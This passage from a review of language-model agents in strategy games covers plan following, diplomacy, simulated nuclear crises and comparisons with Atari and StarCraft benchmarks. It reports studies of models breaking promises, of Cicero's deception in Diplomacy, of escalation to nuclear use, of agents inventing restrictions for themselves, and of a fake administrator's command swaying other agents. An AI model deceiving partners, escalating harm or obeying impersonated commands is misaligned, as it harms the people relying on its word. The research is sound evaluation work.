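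On the household tasks, Gemma-4-26B followed 92 per cent of the shortest plans, but only 50 per cent of those with four or five steps and none with eight or more. A plan counts as failed if the model misses a single step, so these percentages aren't comparable with those from Civilization. The steep decline is still a bad sign for games in which winning can take dozens of steps.

Oota and colleagues then had software enforce the structure of the plan. The success rate rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on software repair. Following the plan more closely may not explain all of the improvement, because the approach that worked best on the household tasks also tries several plans and keeps the most promising attempt.

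Following a plan helps only if the plan is good. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by programming agents using four models. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and helped agents fix more problems, but agents with a poor plan did worse than agents with none. An agent in Civilization that faithfully carried out a bad plan would score 100 per cent on the benchmark's second measure.

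The causes probably differ from case to case. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents moving around simple grids, and estimated their beliefs both by asking them and by examining the models' internal activity. The relevant information was often present in the model but not reflected in its moves, although the researchers note that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

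Poor memory is a likely cause of failure in longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tested computer use by models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found that agents forgot information they had gathered early if they kept it only in condensed reasoning. They also failed to correct errors they had already noticed. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, the most common failures included agents never using follow-ups and inventing restrictions for themselves.

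But better notes are not always enough. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), an agent had to stop a cat from reaching the edge of a board. Its long strategy notes contained the right principle, to close off the whole area early, but the agent did not act before the cat got close to the edge. SAGA's surplus soldiers in Freeciv, described earlier, are a similar case.

The Freeciv programs that Huang and Xiao had models write are less exposed to this problem, because a rule in the program gives the orders directly. For an agent that plays turn by turn, a harness could similarly queue each planned action, show it to the agent when it is due, and require the agent to carry it out or cancel it with a reason. The reasons would also help to distinguish plans the agent forgot from those it dropped deliberately. Andrews and colleagues suggest task queues and scheduled checks as possible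 improvements but haven't tested them.

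## What do diplomacy and war in these games reveal about agents?

An agent that drops one of its own plans mostly hurts itself, but breaking a plan made with other players is a different kind of failure. Two players in a duel have little to offer each other, but alliances can be useful in games with three or more.

Suppose player A has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and B and C have 25 per cent each. If B attacks A alone, the war weakens both, and the chances might become 30 per cent for A, 22 for B and 48 for C. B has stopped the leader but reduced its own chances, while C has gained by doing nothing. If B and C attack together, the chances might become 20, 40 and 40. Both allies gain, although each would still prefer the other to do most of the fighting. Once A has fallen behind, each ally's most dangerous rival is the other, so they no longer have a reason to stay allied.

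The software enforces some agreements, such as peace treaties and defensive pacts in Civilization VI, but not a promise to attack France next spring or leave a border undefended. The value of such a promise depends on how much the other player trusts whoever made it.

### What a broken treaty gains and costs

Suppose a player has research treaties with three neighbours, each worth 2 points a turn. One neighbour leaves a city unguarded, and seizing it would bring 60 points at once. The victim would cancel its treaty, and the other two might cancel theirs too, since they could be attacked next.

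| Turns left | Gain from the city | Net result if only the victim cancels | Net result if all three cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | −140 | −540 |
| 20 | 60 | +20 | −60 |
| 5 | 60 | +50 | +30 |

The attack is worthwhile whenever fewer than 30 turns remain if only the victim reacts, but only in the last ten turns if all three react. Reputation therefore protects treaties for longer, provided the other players notice the attack and remember it. An agent whose harness discards old messages may forget who betrayed it.

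Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) proved in *Welfare Diplomacy* that, in a simplified war game with at least six players, an agreement to disarm is stable in almost every year because the others can rearm and punish a player who cheats. It can fail two years before the end, when a cheater can seize undefended territory and the others no longer have time to retaliate.

An agent can also look treacherous because of the discount factor used in its training. Suppose betraying an ally gains a 60-point city but loses 6 points on every future turn. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn would count those future losses as at most 54 points, so it would take the city on the first turn of the game.

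### Bargaining and lying in Unciv

Chen and colleagues report that a language model in the Civilization V CivBench conducts diplomacy by setting a value from −100 to 100 for its relationship with each other player, so it cannot make a promise in words. Wang and colleagues added conversation to Unciv by connecting the game to the chat service Discord. Every five turns their agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, could make up to three proposals, such as an alliance, joint research or a joint attack on a third player.

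Four versions of the agent played against one another. The other players accepted 73 to 77 per cent of offers of joint research, which benefits both sides at once. They rejected almost all proposals for a joint attack, which require a partner to take a risk based on a promise. The two simplest versions had none of these proposals accepted, and the most successful version had 12.5 per cent accepted.

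That version could also simulate future turns before deciding, and it had the highest average score, 39.2 against 17.6 for the simplest version. But the simulator held diplomatic relations fixed, so when the agent simulated declaring war, the forecast could include captured cities but not the loss of friends, which matters most in the treaty example.

Wang and colleagues tested bargaining separately. A buyer opened with a set offer, such as 20 gold for two luxury gems, and the two sides had up to four rounds to agree. The team simulated 20 turns to find each side's limit, the price at which the trade stopped being worthwhile. It then gave each side a market price within 20 per cent of its own true limit. The buyer's score ranged from 0 for paying its own maximum to 100 for paying the seller's lowest acceptable price.

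Against the same five models, human experts averaged 83 as buyers and GPT-4 averaged 67. When the experts played GPT-4, they scored 70.6 as buyers and GPT-4 scored 41.3 as buyer, so the experts got the better deal in both roles.

In the deception test, one player wrote a misleading message about the game and another judged whether to believe it. Against the same five models, human experts succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time and GPT-4 80.9 per cent, and GPT-4 did not beat the experts against any of the five. These results contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 deceived better than humans. The five models deceived GPT-4 less often than they deceived the experts, in about 33 per cent of attempts compared with 48 per cent.

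Even that may not show skill at spotting lies. Every message in the test came from a player instructed to deceive, so a judge that distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. Mistral-7B believed nearly every message, which suggests that the test partly measured how trusting each model was. One of the sample "lies" is little more than a friendly offer of joint research and cultural exchange. Because the deceivers were following instructions, the results measure ability, not whether a model would choose to lie.

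### Cicero and the argument over its honesty

Researchers have studied promises most closely in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power in the early twentieth century and compete for supply centres, which support armies and fleets. The first to hold 18 centres wins. In the full version, players exchange private messages, then secretly write orders that all take effect at once. A unit usually needs support from another to dislodge a defender, so players have to ask each other for help, but no rule makes them keep their word.

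In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, trained on games between people, with a separate planning algorithm that chose the moves. In 40 games in an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest because they had trained it to write messages that matched its planned moves. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023). In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea against England, then assured England that it would help defend that sea. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne also counts the research on Cicero as evidence of a troubling tendency towards deception.

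Part of this disagreement is about what counts as deception. Cicero replanned every turn, so it could make a promise that matched its current plan and break it when the plan changed. That doesn't explain the North Sea case, where the agreement with Germany came before the assurance to England. Cicero may not have needed deception to win, though. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that traced Cicero's success mainly to better strategy, not better communication.

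### Which promises do language models break?

Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lets ordinary language models play full Diplomacy without special training. For each unit, the harness describes the nearest enemies and unclaimed centres and lists the legal moves. Each agent keeps a private diary and labels every other power on a scale from enemy to ally. In the standard test, the model being tested plays France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, with three rounds of messages before each set of moves.

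The reliability figures are the percentages of promises broken. GPT-4o identified the promises that four models made over eight games each, then judged whether the next set of orders kept them.

| Promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10.4 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Not to attack each other | 18.9 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 49.3 |
| To attack someone together | 59.8 | 78.1 | 62.3 | 61.6 |
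| To support another unit | 65.8 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 71.8 |

The models broke between 35 per cent (Gemini-2.5-Flash) and 51 per cent (Kimi-K2) of their promises. Duffy and colleagues call the broken promises betrayals and suggest that the models keep the promises that require the least sacrifice.

Incompetence could produce much the same pattern. The game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders in the standard test, and support orders were often invalid. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that meant to help but wrote the order wrongly would appear to have broken its word. Promises not to interfere are the easiest to keep by accident, because a unit can usually keep them by staying where it is. With basic instructions, Mistral-Small told its units to hold their positions 59 per cent of the time. Incompetence is a weaker explanation for Kimi-K2's record on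 non-aggression, since a player rarely attacks a neighbour by mistake.

The overall rates also depend on what the models promised. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to attack someone together, a kind of promise that all four models usually broke. If Gemini-2.5-Flash had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2, it would have broken about 40 per cent of them, so the difference in mix accounts for a third of the gap between the two models. The judging adds uncertainty too. Three runs of GPT-4o agreed on 84 per cent of a sample of 50 messages, but runs of the same model may share mistakes.

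Negotiation may restrain some models as well as give them chances to deceive. When Duffy and colleagues switched off all messages, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With messages, it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. o3 kept good relations with the other powers even as its army grew, and the researchers suspect that this made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. Most models had worse relations with the other powers as they gained centres, much as we would expect from the three-player example.

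The team also tested which kinds of persuasion work on a model. It set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over using one method. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message posing as an administrator's command changed the other powers' attitudes more than twice as much as the most successful honest or dishonest argument. Mistral-Small played all the other powers, so other models may be harder to fool.

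### Escalation in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also tested whether models turn disputes into wars. Eight copies of a model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios.

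In the neutral scenario, where no attack had taken place, countries run by GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 points and those run by GPT-4 averaged 9.8. Those run by Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat scored below 5. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat were nuclear. The share was 7.1 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training in following instructions and avoiding harm. One explanation it produced for a nuclear attack was simply a desire for peace in the world. All five models tended to build up their armies in every scenario.

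Those models are now several generations old. Payne tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 two-player nuclear crises. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player.

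The table shows how often each model's actions reached three levels on Payne's scale, as a percentage of its games.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

The first column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. The scale places a threat of strategic attack above limited nuclear use, so a model that went straight to the threat would count as having used nuclear weapons even if it fired none. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars in the last column came from the accident rule, after it had chosen something less extreme. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once.

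The absence of concessions is harder to explain away. Eight of the options involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them in 21 games, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on nearly three-quarters of their turns, and Gemini 3 Flash did so on half. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the nuclear range it usually went further than it had said it would. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust in order to exploit it.

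Payne's main example of GPT-5.2 doing the same is weaker because the model's final announcement was honest. On the last turn shown, it announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, but the accident rule turned its choice into full nuclear war. On the turn before, it had bluffed by doing less than it announced.

GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently under deadlines. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from nuclear posturing to somewhere above a strategic threat. However, the games with deadlines also used different stories, including a threatened regime and fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

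Empire-building games provide less evidence. In their ethics statement, Chen and colleagues list "some models' hyper-focus on nuclear weapons" among the behaviours they saw in Civilization V, and they advise against using similar agents for real-world decisions for now. They don't name the models or say how often this happened there, and the built-in AI handles the fighting in that benchmark, so the remark is more a reason to look at the logs than a result.

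### Disposition, or just the rules of the game?

Some researchers take betrayal and escalation in these games as evidence of how agents treat others under pressure. Payne argues that a model that seems restrained in one test may be dangerous in another, because safety training may give it a high threshold for aggression that a deadline can push it past. Agents at work will also face rivals and deadlines, sometimes while losing.

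Others can argue that the games' rules and instructions encourage this behaviour. Diplomacy has one winner, and people who lie in it are not usually dishonest elsewhere. Wang and colleagues changed Unciv so that only conquest counts as victory, and listed spreading misinformation among the available actions. One of Payne's crisis scenarios included a line telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which makes Gemini's talk of using its reputation for unpredictability less surprising. On this view, even the nuclear strike on France in the Civilization VI game described earlier shows only that the agent was trying to win.

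The rules can't fully explain how models behave, because different models behave differently under the same rules. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats in a 16-turn game. These are single games, but they suggest that behaviour also depends on the model. The difference could reflect a disposition towards others, or only how competitively each model plays.

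One way to separate these explanations is to change what the model believes about the stakes. Rivera and colleagues normally told their models that their actions would have real consequences. They also tested telling GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 that the scenario was a simulation with no effect on human lives. If the models escalated because they thought it was only a game, being told so should have made them more aggressive. Average escalation did not change significantly, and GPT-3.5 may have taken fewer violent actions. But ten runs per version could miss a moderate effect, and the models may not have believed either description. Newer models may also be better at recognizing an artificial scenario.

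Changing the payoffs has produced clearer results. In Welfare Diplomacy, a variant that Mukobi and colleagues designed, players earn points each year for every supply centre they hold beyond their number of military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years and nobody wins, so everyone can do well by disarming. Language-model agents took far fewer centres from one another under these rules than in standard Diplomacy. Much of the conquest in the standard game therefore seems to be a response to what it rewards.

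In the same experiment, Mukobi and colleagues added a player that cooperated until the others had disarmed, then attacked them, and later disarmed in time to collect its own points. The language models kept attributing peaceful motives to this player long after it had become hostile. An agent that keeps every treaty can still be a poor partner if it doesn't respond when others break theirs.

Instructions also affect how aggressively models play. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76 and ended its use of nuclear weapons. Wording can also make models more aggressive. When Duffy and colleagues told models that their units were "conquistadors, not castle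 guards", the share of Mistral-Small's orders that told units to hold position fell from 59 to 24 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports this only narrowly, because it used one small model and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. It shows that telling a model to think about peace can make it more peaceful, but not whether the effect would last under a deadline and in a losing position, where GPT-5.2's restraint broke down.

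The de-escalation instruction is also the closest these studies come to telling an agent to keep its promises. A direct test could start pairs of games from the same saved position, with a treaty already in force and a neighbour's city unguarded. In one game of each pair, researchers would instruct the agent to keep its agreements even if that made it lose. If the agent broke treaties only in the other game, the most likely explanation would be that it had assumed betrayal was allowed. If it broke them in both, its behaviour would be much harder to excuse by pointing to the game's rules. Before giving its orders, the agent should also record privately whether it intends to keep the treaty, so that researchers can tell a betrayal from a mistaken order.

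Such a test would need fewer games than a comparison of win rates, because an agent can make many promises in one game. Detecting a fall in broken promises from 50 to 40 per cent would take about 385 promises in each version, by the formula used earlier for win rates. The real number would be somewhat higher, because promises from the same game are not independent.

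## How do these games compare with Atari and StarCraft as tests?

Researchers relied on Atari games and StarCraft to test agents long before they tested language models on Civilization. But most Atari games and StarCraft matches give players no chance to make promises, so they can't test whether an agent breaks one. Empire-building games are slow and expensive to run, so they are worth using only where they measure something that a cheaper game can't.

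### Atari: many small games and one formula

The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013, lets a program play games for the Atari 2600 console. The program receives the screen image, chooses among up to 18 joystick actions, and is rewarded with the points it scores. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats Bellemare's three reasons for choosing these games: they are varied enough to support claims about general ability, each is interesting enough to resemble a problem an agent might face in practice, and independent designers made them, so researchers could not tailor them to their own methods.

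Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random player's score) / (human player's score − random player's score)

Scores are scaled so that random play counts as 0 per cent and the human baseline as 100 per cent. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098 and the human player −4,337, so a score of about −10,700 counts as 50 per cent. The best possible score, −3,272, is only 108 per cent, but in Beam Rider DeepMind's earlier program MuZero reached 27,469 per cent.

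This difference makes averages misleading. MuZero's mean over 57 games was 5,662 per cent and Agent57's was 4,766, but Beam Rider alone contributed about 480 points to MuZero's mean. MuZero was below the human baseline on six games, and in Venture it did no better than random play. Badia and colleagues therefore also report a mean that caps each game at 100 per cent, which is 100 for Agent57 and 90 for MuZero.

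The Atari games that learning agents took longest to play well pose two of the difficulties that agents face in Freeciv. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. In Skiing, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the agent receives its whole reward at the end of the run, which makes credit assignment difficult.

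Agent57 deals with the lack of points by giving itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, but pursuing this reward can conflict with scoring. In an example from Badia and colleagues, picking up a coin in a room earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the agent scores best by walking straight to the coin but explores most by avoiding it. Agent57 therefore learns 32 versions of its policy, ranging from those that explore heavily and have short horizons to those that pursue only points and have long horizons. Before each episode, a controller chooses a version based on their recent scores.

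The controller also helps with late rewards, because it can choose a discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9999. A related agent passed the human baseline in Skiing with 0.9999, but became very unstable when it used that value in every game. Choosing a discount factor once per episode would solve only part of the problem in Freeciv, where the suitable value changes as the empire grows.

Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. It passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is more than 40 years of continuous play. The result shows reasonable play on every game, but not mastery. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may underestimate what people can do, and they count each game's best average during training as its final score.

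Later agents learn much faster on some games. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), a successor to Agent57 called MEME scored about 862,000 in Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 reached about 763,000 after 90 billion. In Alien, though, MEME's score after a billion frames was about a third of Agent57's final score.

### Language models play Atari badly and program it well

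General models have useful knowledge about these games. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o played seven hard-exploration games without practice. In Freeway, Gravitar and Solaris, it matched or beat learning agents that had trained for hundreds of thousands of steps. In Gravitar, it recognized its own ship and an enemy, worked out that it should fire, and earned 250 points at once. But GPT-4o often failed to carry out sensible ideas. Small open models did far worse in *TextAtari* (2025), which describes the screen in words, scoring below 10 per cent of human level in more than 90 per cent of the scenarios.

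In a broader test in November 2026, *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine models on 20 games. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but none of the strongest models of autumn 2026. Each model played ten 30-second runs per game, and the game paused while the model generated its response. *AtariBench* also tested reinforcement learning agents on the 16 games for which such agents were publicly available. These specialist agents ranked first on 14 of the 16.

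The models mostly understood the rules but misread movement. In Breakout, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as heading down and to the right when it was heading down and to the left, then moved the paddle right five times. Another model reviewed 300 sampled turns and found 106 failures, of which it attributed 41 to misjudging how things were moving or would move, and only one to misunderstanding the task. On separate multiple-choice questions about motion, the best model was right 74 per cent of the time.

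More memory could make models less accurate. Fu and colleagues took 28 cases in which a model had misjudged where something was and asked it again. Such errors remained in 39 per cent of the answers when the model saw the whole recent history, compared with 11 per cent when it saw only the current frame. An old frame of Breakout is of little use, while in Civilization a note about an army seen 20 turns ago may still matter. A harness that works well for one of these tests may therefore work poorly for the other.

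Models of the same generation do much better when they write a program to play the game. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote and revised a program to play Breakout. An early version returned the ball reliably but finished with 387 points because the ball got stuck in a loop that hit no new bricks. After reviewing the recording, GPT-5.4 added a rule that shifts the paddle slightly when the score hasn't risen for a while. With further changes, the program reached the maximum score of 864. The program at first read the ball's position from the game's memory, and a later version used only the screen image.

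Weng then repeated the process on all 57 games without human help, using at most 20 million frames per run. With the better of two kinds of input for each game, the median human-normalised score was 0.83. Two versions of PPO, the learning method that CivRealm also uses, had medians of 0.80 and 0.98. Agent57's median was 19, but it used thousands of times as many frames.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on six games. In three of them, model-written programs beat PPO trained for 20 million steps, mostly after using fewer than 60,000 steps themselves. In Pong, a program that moved the paddle to the ball's current height lost by 8 points. The model changed it to aim for where the ball would be five steps later, and the program won the next game by 18. The programs received a list of objects with their positions and speeds, so they didn't have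 to interpret the picture. The scores are also the best from 20 attempts, and 72 per cent of attempts fell short of the best earlier attempt in the same run.

This approach struggles with Montezuma's Revenge. Weng's best result there was 400 points, from a fixed sequence of 86 stored manoeuvres. The program followed the sequence without reacting to the screen, so it could not recover if one manoeuvre went wrong. Short programs are better suited to games that reward quick reactions than to games that need a long plan, which makes GPT-6 Astra's success with programs for Freeciv more impressive.

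### StarCraft: a skilled opponent who doesn't wait

StarCraft and its sequel are real-time strategy games. Players gather resources, build a base and command an army, as in Civilization, but everyone acts at once and the game continues while they think. Each player sees only the area around their own units and buildings.

Hidden information matters more here because strategies counter one another. A player who spends everything on workers will be rich later but may lose to an early attack. A player who builds defences can stop that attack but falls behind one who builds workers instead. Good players therefore scout, guess what the opponent is preparing, and adapt before it arrives.

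These counters also complicate training. An agent that practises only against its latest self can cycle from attacking early to defending to building workers and back again, without becoming better overall. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) avoided this by training in a league. Its main agents played against both current and earlier versions, so they could not forget how to beat an old strategy. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses that the main agents then had to learn to fix.

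AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded games between people, which taught it the basics of how to build a base and an army. Agents that started without this training did not win a single game in the 2017 experiment described earlier. Qi and colleagues criticize AlphaStar for relying heavily on human demonstrations and long training. A similar agent for Civilization would need a large archive of human games, each lasting hours instead of minutes.

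DeepMind also limited how quickly AlphaStar could act and made it view the map through a camera, as people do. Without such limits, a program can win by controlling every soldier in a battle at once, even with a weak strategy. Even with the limits, its actions may be more precise than a person's. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, the top league of human players, so its result is easier to interpret than a win over a built-in AI.

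### Language models at StarCraft today

Current models have been tested on StarCraft both as players and as programmers. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, October 2026) gives each model one hour to write a bot, a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War. The model can play practice games and study what went wrong. Each model writes five bots, and every bot plays 18 games against each of 13 others, ten of which people wrote for serious competition.

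GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but it won only 7 per cent of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three top human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The task is easier than a normal tournament because there are only three maps and both sides always play the same one of StarCraft's three races, but the one-hour limit makes it harder.

Astra's perfect record in one-on-one Freeciv came under easier conditions, so it doesn't show that Freeciv is an easier game. Its Freeciv programs had no set time limit for development, and they played against a built-in AI, a much weaker kind of opponent. Programmers have spent years improving StarCraft bots against one another, while a built-in AI only has to entertain people. Astra's record might be quite different against a Freeciv equivalent of Stardust.

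Each model plays 1,170 games in this test, whereas all the models in the Civilization VI CivBench played 23 games combined. Some uncertainty remains even with the extra games, because most of the random variation comes from which bot a model happens to write. The win rates of Gemini 4 Argon's five bots differed by up to 18 percentage points, and GPT-6 Astra's differed by up to 9. Comparing two models more precisely would therefore require more bots from each rather than more games per bot.

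The harness may also affect the results. The September version of *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) found GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied. By October Astra was well ahead, but each model was now running on its own company's software instead of a shared harness, and most were using a higher reasoning setting.

In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, the models play live instead. The game doesn't pause while they reason, so longer reasoning delays their commands. The best agent in 171 matches between agents was Astra at a very high reasoning setting, which won all 18 of its games but gave only 12.6 commands a minute. Swerdlow concludes that no model played above beginner level and that a human beginner using a simple early attack would have beaten them all. This is one observer's judgment, since no people played in the ranked matches.

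Many of the defeats came from thinking at the wrong moment. Some agents sent a single worker to harass the enemy base, and their opponents spent dozens of seconds considering how to respond and did nothing else. In a 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 issued six batches of commands and never produced a soldier. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex software sometimes split the work among separate copies of the model, which barely communicated. The copy in charge of the army sent each new soldier to attack alone. CivRealm's separate unit controllers failed to coordinate in a similar way.

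Thinking longer did not always hurt. Astra won more often at higher reasoning settings, while GPT-5.6 Sol did best at medium. With only 18 games per setting, these differences could easily be luck. Turn-based games can't be used to measure the harm from slow thinking, because an agent that spends ten minutes on every move is as safe as one that spends a second.

Other benchmarks reduce time pressure to examine strategy. In the Red Alert benchmark from *From Winning to Understanding*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, models give occasional broad orders that software carries out, much as in Vox Deorum. Across three kinds of test, six models played 30-minute matches in which they faced opponents with different styles, played one another, or had to follow human instructions such as surrounding the enemy. No model was best at everything. The instruction test has no close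 equivalent in the Civilization benchmarks, which give agents advice before the game.

*RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) pauses the game while the model decides. It uses Beyond All Reason, a free game with 554 types of unit and building, compared with 96 in StarCraft II. Models still struggled in matches that people could win, especially when they had to work with allies or face several opponents. Because the game was paused, slow reactions can't explain these failures. Adding players seems to make the game harder in itself, which most StarCraft tests don't measure because they are one-on-one.

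### Can one scale cover several games?

In *DSGBench*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to put six games on a common scale: StarCraft II, Freeciv (through CivRealm), Diplomacy, Street Fighter III, Werewolf and Stratego. They combined measurements from these games into scores for five abilities, and those into an overall score. The six models they tested are now old, but the results show how such a scale works.

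| Ability | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic planning | 72.9 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Real-time decisions | 48.5 | 40.5 | 37.0 |
| Social reasoning | 60.2 | 83.3 | 0 |
| Team collaboration | 22.5 | 34.3 | 0 |
| Adaptive learning | 64.2 | 52.8 | 17.7 |
| Overall | 56.2 | 54.1 | 10.9 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash comes first overall, and it would still be slightly ahead if every ability counted equally. If social reasoning counted twice as much as each of the others, GPT-4o would lead by more than three points. The games don't determine the right weights, so the overall ranking partly reflects which weights the researchers chose.

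On real-time decisions, Llama-3.1-8B scored within four points of GPT-4o, even though it often failed to produce valid actions and got zero for three abilities. One likely reason is that the score includes actions per minute, which a model can raise without playing well. An in-game score that rewards units has the same weakness.

A shared scale also depends on each game testing the ability assigned to it. Tang and colleagues chose their measurements based on expert views of each game's mechanics. Kim and colleagues checked their five mini-games by asking people to rate which abilities each one required. Every mini-game was rated highest for the ability it was meant to test, although it also required others. These ratings support reporting the results separately more than they support adding them up.

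### The comparison in one table

Qi and colleagues compare CivRealm with 11 other environments on nine features, and only CivRealm has all nine. Some of the entries depend on how one defines the feature. For example, Qi and colleagues describe a general-sum game as one where cooperation and competition coexist, yet they say Diplomacy isn't one, even though it fits that description because players can hardly advance without allies.

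Under a stricter definition, they have a point. If a win is worth 1 and a draw splits that 1 among the survivors, the total is constant, so one player's gain is always a loss for others. By that definition, Civilization VI isn't general-sum either, because it has only one winner, but Freeciv is, because allies can win together.

Tang and colleagues call StarCraft II multi-goal and Qi and colleagues do not, apparently because they count goals differently. A StarCraft player has one final goal, winning, but pursues many smaller goals along the way. The nine features leave out speed, cost, human baselines and the strength of available opponents, which the table below includes. Other games often do better on these measures.

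| | Atari | StarCraft | Empire-building games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a game | Usually minutes; 30 seconds in AtariBench | Usually under 30 minutes | Hours or days for people; 2–8 hours for agents in Civilization VI |
| Decisions per game | About 140 model calls in 30 seconds | About 450 rounds in DSGBench | 141 rounds in DSGBench; thousands of tool calls in Civilization VI |
| Time pressure | High, unless the game pauses | High, unless the game pauses | None in turn-based play |
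| Players | Usually one | Usually two | Two to eight in most tests |
| Ways to win | None; the aim is points | One | Three to six, depending on the game |
| Negotiation | None | None in these tests | Treaties and trade, sometimes conversation |
| Model cost per run | $2.61 for 30 seconds | $0.42 to $21 for the top ten agents in Brood War Bench | $31 to $229 in Civilization VI |
| Speed of simulation | Very fast; billions of frames in training | Fast enough for 1,170 test games per model | Slow; often hours per game |
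| Human baseline | A score for every game, possibly too low | Ranked players and strong human-written bots | Rarely measured; the built-in AI stands in |
| Best trained agent | Above the baseline on all 57 games | Grandmaster level in StarCraft II | No strong agent for a full game |
| Best language-model result | Perfect score in Breakout, by a program | 7% of games against the three top bots, by programs | All one-on-one Freeciv games at normal difficulty, by programs |

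The number of decisions an agent makes depends as much on the harness as on the game. Tang and colleagues count more than three times as many rounds in StarCraft II as in Freeciv, but Andrews and colleagues record thousands of tool calls in one game of Civilization VI.

The Atari figure in the table comes from 200 short runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cost $522 in total. At that rate, an hour of play would cost about $313, more than any of the Civilization VI games. Atari is cheap for trained agents and finished programs, which can play without calling a language model. For a model that chooses every action, it is cheap only because a short run can be informative. Fu and colleagues found that in 18 of their 20 games, ten runs per game were enough to distinguish clearly between strong and weak settings or between models and random play. Telling models apart by their win rates in Civilization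 takes far more games.

### Choosing a test for a question

Researchers should usually test a new learning method on Atari first. If the method is meant to handle late rewards, the Atari game Skiing tests this without rivals, diplomacy or a growing empire. When an agent fails in Freeciv, the cause could be the delay before the reward, the number of possible orders, hidden information or the choice of reward. Atari's score also works well as a reward because the aim is to score points, and no separate victory condition can conflict with it.

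StarCraft is the better test of whether an agent can act in time against an opponent who is trying to exploit it, and it has by far the strongest opponents. A result against the Stardust bot or a ranked human player is fairly easy to interpret, but beating the built-in AI in Civilization doesn't show how the agent would do against a competent person. Researchers could address this by having people play the same saved starts as the agents, though each game would take many hours.

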